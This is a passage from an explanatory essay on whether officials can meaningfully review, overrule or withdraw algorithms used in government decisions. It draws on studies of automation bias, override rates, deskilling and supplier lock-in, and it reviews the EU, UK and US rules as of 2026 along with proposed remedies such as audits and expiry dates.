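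Training a model on past decisions would hide the choice without removing it, because the model would pick up the priorities of whoever made those decisions. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a year in which unemployment rose while inflation stayed high. They replaced four of the twelve committee members with people known for worrying about inflation in one version, and about jobs in another. After four meetings, the two committees' rates differed by 1.68 percentage points, although both had seen the same data. In a separate test based on the high inflation of 2021 and 2022, telling the committee to care only about inflation raised its rate by 0.06 percentage points per meeting. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first built up over four meetings. But they suggest that a legislature that wrote a goal into such a system's instructions could have less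 influence than the person who chose its simulated members.

The algorithm could keep the choice visible by reporting both plans and the value of λ at which the better plan changes, which is about 0.43 in the example. Officials who answer to voters would then make the decision. A minister would have to defend in public either 4% inflation under the slower plan or 750,000 lost jobs under the faster one.

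## Can people overrule or withdraw an algorithm once it is in use?

A minister who sees two interest-rate plans side by side can reject the one the algorithm prefers. Many laws rely on officials in benefits offices to notice when the software is wrong, but these officials usually see only one recommendation and have many other cases waiting. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

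Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that most people can't reliably do what the policies require. Some follow bad advice. Police officers in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Other people reject good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

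### What officials do when they can say no

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third group, which in practice offered them little. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to think about each decision, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

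A low override rate doesn't prove that review has failed, because the software may usually be right. Take two offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong ones corrected | 10 | 40 |
| Right ones replaced with wrong decisions | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 90 | 220 |

Office B looks more independent but makes more than twice as many mistakes. Some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if staff hardly ever disagree with the software, so Office B would find it easier to comply. The Polish figure doesn't show how many mistakes the clerks missed. But 44% of job centres told the government that the profiling was useless in their daily work, so many clerks were apparently accepting results they didn't value.

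A technical fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how officials respond to incorrect risk scores. In Allegheny County, screeners take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records. The software flags the most serious cases, and screeners need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For a while, the fault fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong.

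In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have had good reasons, since the county went on to offer services to the family in more than half of the understated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated in that range.

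This is the best evidence that human review can work, but it has limits. Screeners still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake, though they may have had other grounds for concern. Also, the fault was in the data, and the screeners could look up the correct data themselves. They might not have noticed a flaw in the model's formula.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias more directly in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. These results are reassuring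 about algorithms in particular, but they don't rule out that people trusted both too much.

In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence, or accepting advice when it fits what one already believes, also occurred with human advice. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. If it's right, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

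### Judges who go their own way

Judges have more freedom than clerks to ignore a risk score, and they use that freedom. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges frequently jailed defendants whom the risk tool recommended releasing. Some judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that part of the racial gap in Kentucky arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often.

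In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. That increase faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation of only the first few months would have overestimated the law's effect.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the tool automatically would have made them worse. In the New York simulation, by contrast, a model made clearly better decisions than the judges, so a good result for one risk model can't justify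 using another.

### Why some reviewers catch mistakes

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for why people accept an algorithm's recommendations without checking them. For example, a caseworker might have 40 recommendations to review in a seven-hour day. If checking one properly takes 30 minutes and accepting one without checking takes two, she can check at most 12 and has to accept the other 28. If her manager raises the number to 100 because the software has made the office "more efficient", she can check only seven. Part of the savings that justified the software therefore comes from cutting the time spent reviewing its recommendations.

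Reviewers also need information that the software lacks or may have got wrong. The Allegheny screeners, for example, had heard the call and could open the family's records. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for such information, since Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust advice more even when the advice was wrong.

General training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice. The trial was small and used only written cases, but the doctors knew that AI can be wrong and were free to ignore it.

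Fear of blame can lead reviewers either to accept an algorithm's result or to overrule it. A Polish clerk who accepted the software's result could say that she had followed the system, but if she changed it, she had to defend her own judgment. If an American judge follows the software and releases someone who then commits a murder, the newspapers will print his name, but if he jails a defendant who would have come back to court, nobody will ever find out. This probably explains why Polish clerks almost never overrode the software while American judges often did so to jail people. The same right to overrule the software would have very different effects in the two settings.

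The second Dutch experiment showed that reviewers more easily accept advice that suits their existing views. But advice can also override people's usual preferences. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed that preference up to 90% of the time. So selective adherence doesn't fully explain why people follow advice, and a reviewer with no prejudice of her own may still act on biased recommendations.

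Better AI will make reviewing harder. If a system is right 95% of the time and a caseworker is right 85% of the time, overriding it whenever she disagrees will lower accuracy to 85%. She helps only if she can tell when she is right and the system is wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people outperformed the AI. Human review is therefore most useful where people still have information the system lacks, and a legal duty to review every decision may add little elsewhere.

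### When the old way of working has gone

An algorithm might still be withdrawn even if the office using it can't correct individual decisions. In Poland, clerks changed fewer than 1% of a profiling system's results, but outside institutions brought the system to an end. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom-of-information law and a court case to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

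The job centres still had staff who interviewed unemployed people and could presumably keep doing so without a score. An algorithm is harder to withdraw when nobody remembers how to do the work without it. In Allegheny County, the screeners who resisted faulty scores had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

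The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, so the researchers compared only those done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

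A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, and the doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain it. But the study was observational. The centres did far more examinations in the second period, and tired doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Nobody has done a comparable study of benefits officers or tax inspectors. Their skills might last longer because they depend less on rapid visual judgment, or disappear faster because the office dismisses the people who have them.

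A system also becomes harder to withdraw as records and procedures come to depend on it. The IRS keeps its core tax records in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s, and has repeatedly postponed replacing it. Much of the file is in programming languages that few people now learn, and decades of tax law and dozens of other systems depend on it. It isn't an AI system, but a benefits office would face the same difficulty if it had stopped recording anything its model didn't use. If the model needed only a claimant's income and address, caseworkers who took over again would have no notes on her illness or on the brother staying with her temporarily.

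Suppliers may hold knowledge that the office never had. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had contained serious bugs. Few customers could have had a stronger reason to leave, but the Post Office tried to move to other suppliers and failed. It still ran its branches on Horizon in 2025, when it agreed to pay Fujitsu about £41 million for another year. One case can't show how common this is, and systematic evidence on what governments pay to leave AI suppliers is missing.

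The last obstacle to withdrawing an algorithm is that rivals keep using theirs. A trading firm that switched off its software would soon lose business to faster firms, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that competitors can stop briefly but find longer pauses harder. The evidence for governments is indirect. Mark and Morison argue that the United States, the European Union and China all softened their approach to regulation after 2024, as each gave innovation more weight. That suggests rivalry affects the rules, but it doesn't show that any agency kept a bad system because another country had one. Poland's job centres had no rivals, which may be one reason the government could abolish profiling so easily.

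Many governments still have time to avoid these problems. In a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which Mark and Morison cite, 37% of the 87 public bodies that replied were using AI, while about 70% were testing it or planning to use it. An agency that is only testing a system can keep its staff and records as they are and stop using the system.

### What the law requires in late 2026

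The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by another law, require safeguards, which often include the right to have a person review the decision. Green pointed out that an obvious way around the rule is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

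In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the EU's rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a poor score to a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office couldn't avoid the rules by having caseworkers sign refusals that depended almost entirely on a risk score. Courts still have to decide how much reliance is too much, and a claimant first has to find out that there was a score.

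Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as people can challenge them and ask for human intervention.

The EU's AI Act goes further than a right to complain by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A supplier must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, ignore its output and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fit the evidence better than a bare requirement to involve a human, but telling staff about automation bias may not make them less prone to it. The Act also doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers catch mistakes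 in practice.

These duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them from August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to most of the public-sector uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a formula like Robodebt's. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

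The US Office of Management and Budget issued its main memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, in April 2025. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who run them, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that don't meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. Under a companion memorandum on buying AI, agencies are also supposed to guard against dependence on one supplier.

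"A principal basis" is a better test than "solely", because an algorithm's output can still be a principal basis for a decision that an official signs. But this protection is easier to remove than a law. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and another president could replace it without Congress's approval.

### Matching remedies to failures

A claimant can often spot a mistake that officials have missed, but only if she learns the reason for the decision. A risk score of 0.74 alone gives her nothing to dispute, but if she is told that the reason was her having lived at four addresses this year, she can reply that three of them belong to other women with her name. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to an automated result, and that a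 complicated formula is not enough.

Giving people the reasons for a decision helps them less when the rule itself is bad. Australians won individual appeals against Robodebt while the department went on using the same method on everyone else. A tribunal's finding would therefore have to trigger a review of all similar cases. The reasons an agency gives also have to be the real ones, so it should have to keep a record of what the system recommended before anyone made a decision.

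When reviewers approve recommendations with little scrutiny, Henderson and Scrimgeour suggest making them record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions. The record then shows when the caseworker and the software disagree, and the caseworker stays in practice. But she has to work through the whole case herself, so the office saves little time. It would make sense to do this for a random sample of ordinary cases and for every case with serious consequences, such as taking a child into care.

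An expiry date can keep an algorithm from staying in use just because removing it takes effort. If a city approves a fraud model for 18 months, the model stops unless the council votes to keep it. Green proposes a similar check before an algorithm is first used. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it, and an elected body or the public would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

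However, expiry dates can become a formality. The US Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that it had made temporary, until some lapsed in 2020. A council is likely to renew a fraud model if dropping it would create a six-month backlog. So the trial needs a fixed test of success, and the office needs another way to do the work when the trial ends.

Retaining some manual capacity would make it easier to withdraw an algorithm. For example, in an office with 100,000 claims a year, where an experienced caseworker can decide 1,000, deciding a random 5% by hand would occupy five people. If the software failed, those five couldn't replace it, since they would need 20 years to decide one year's claims. But they could train others, and their decisions would show how the office decides claims without the software's advice. Aviation has a similar problem with pilots who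 rely on automatic controls, and in 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. Keeping the five caseworkers would be politically difficult, because people who do work that software could do are an obvious target for budget cuts.

An independent audit helps when the agency or its supplier has a reason not to look for faults. Poland's audit office could examine the profiling system without relying on the ministry's own opinion of it. Audits work less well when the organisation being audited controls them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but largely lets them decide whether the requirement covers their tools. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 published audits.

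Auditors also need access that the supplier might refuse. Henderson and Scrimgeour want contracts to include inspection rights and "model portability", the right to move a model and its data to another supplier or run it in-house. Agencies have the most power to insist on these terms before they sign. Portability may help little if the agency has no staff who could run the model, or if the product depends on a huge general-purpose model that the supplier doesn't own.

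A government cannot tell from any of this whether its officials still influence decisions, and the example of the two offices shows that override rates don't measure that influence. An office could add known mistakes to its caseworkers' queue and count how many they correct, while making sure that any wrong letters are stopped before they go out. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens. If caseworkers correct only 15 of 100 planted mistakes, their review is weak even if they override a fifth of the decisions they see.

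The office could also hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases. If caseworkers refuse 30% of claims without the software's advice and 45% when they see it, the advice caused the difference, even if caseworkers formally make every decision. The comparison wouldn't show which refusals were right, so someone would have to examine a sample of them.

An elected council could test its control over an algorithm by changing a rule and timing how long decisions take to change. If it votes to stop counting temporary guests as household members, and a year later the software still refuses families because of their guests since the supplier hasn't updated it, the council has lost control of that policy, even though caseworkers can override any refusal.
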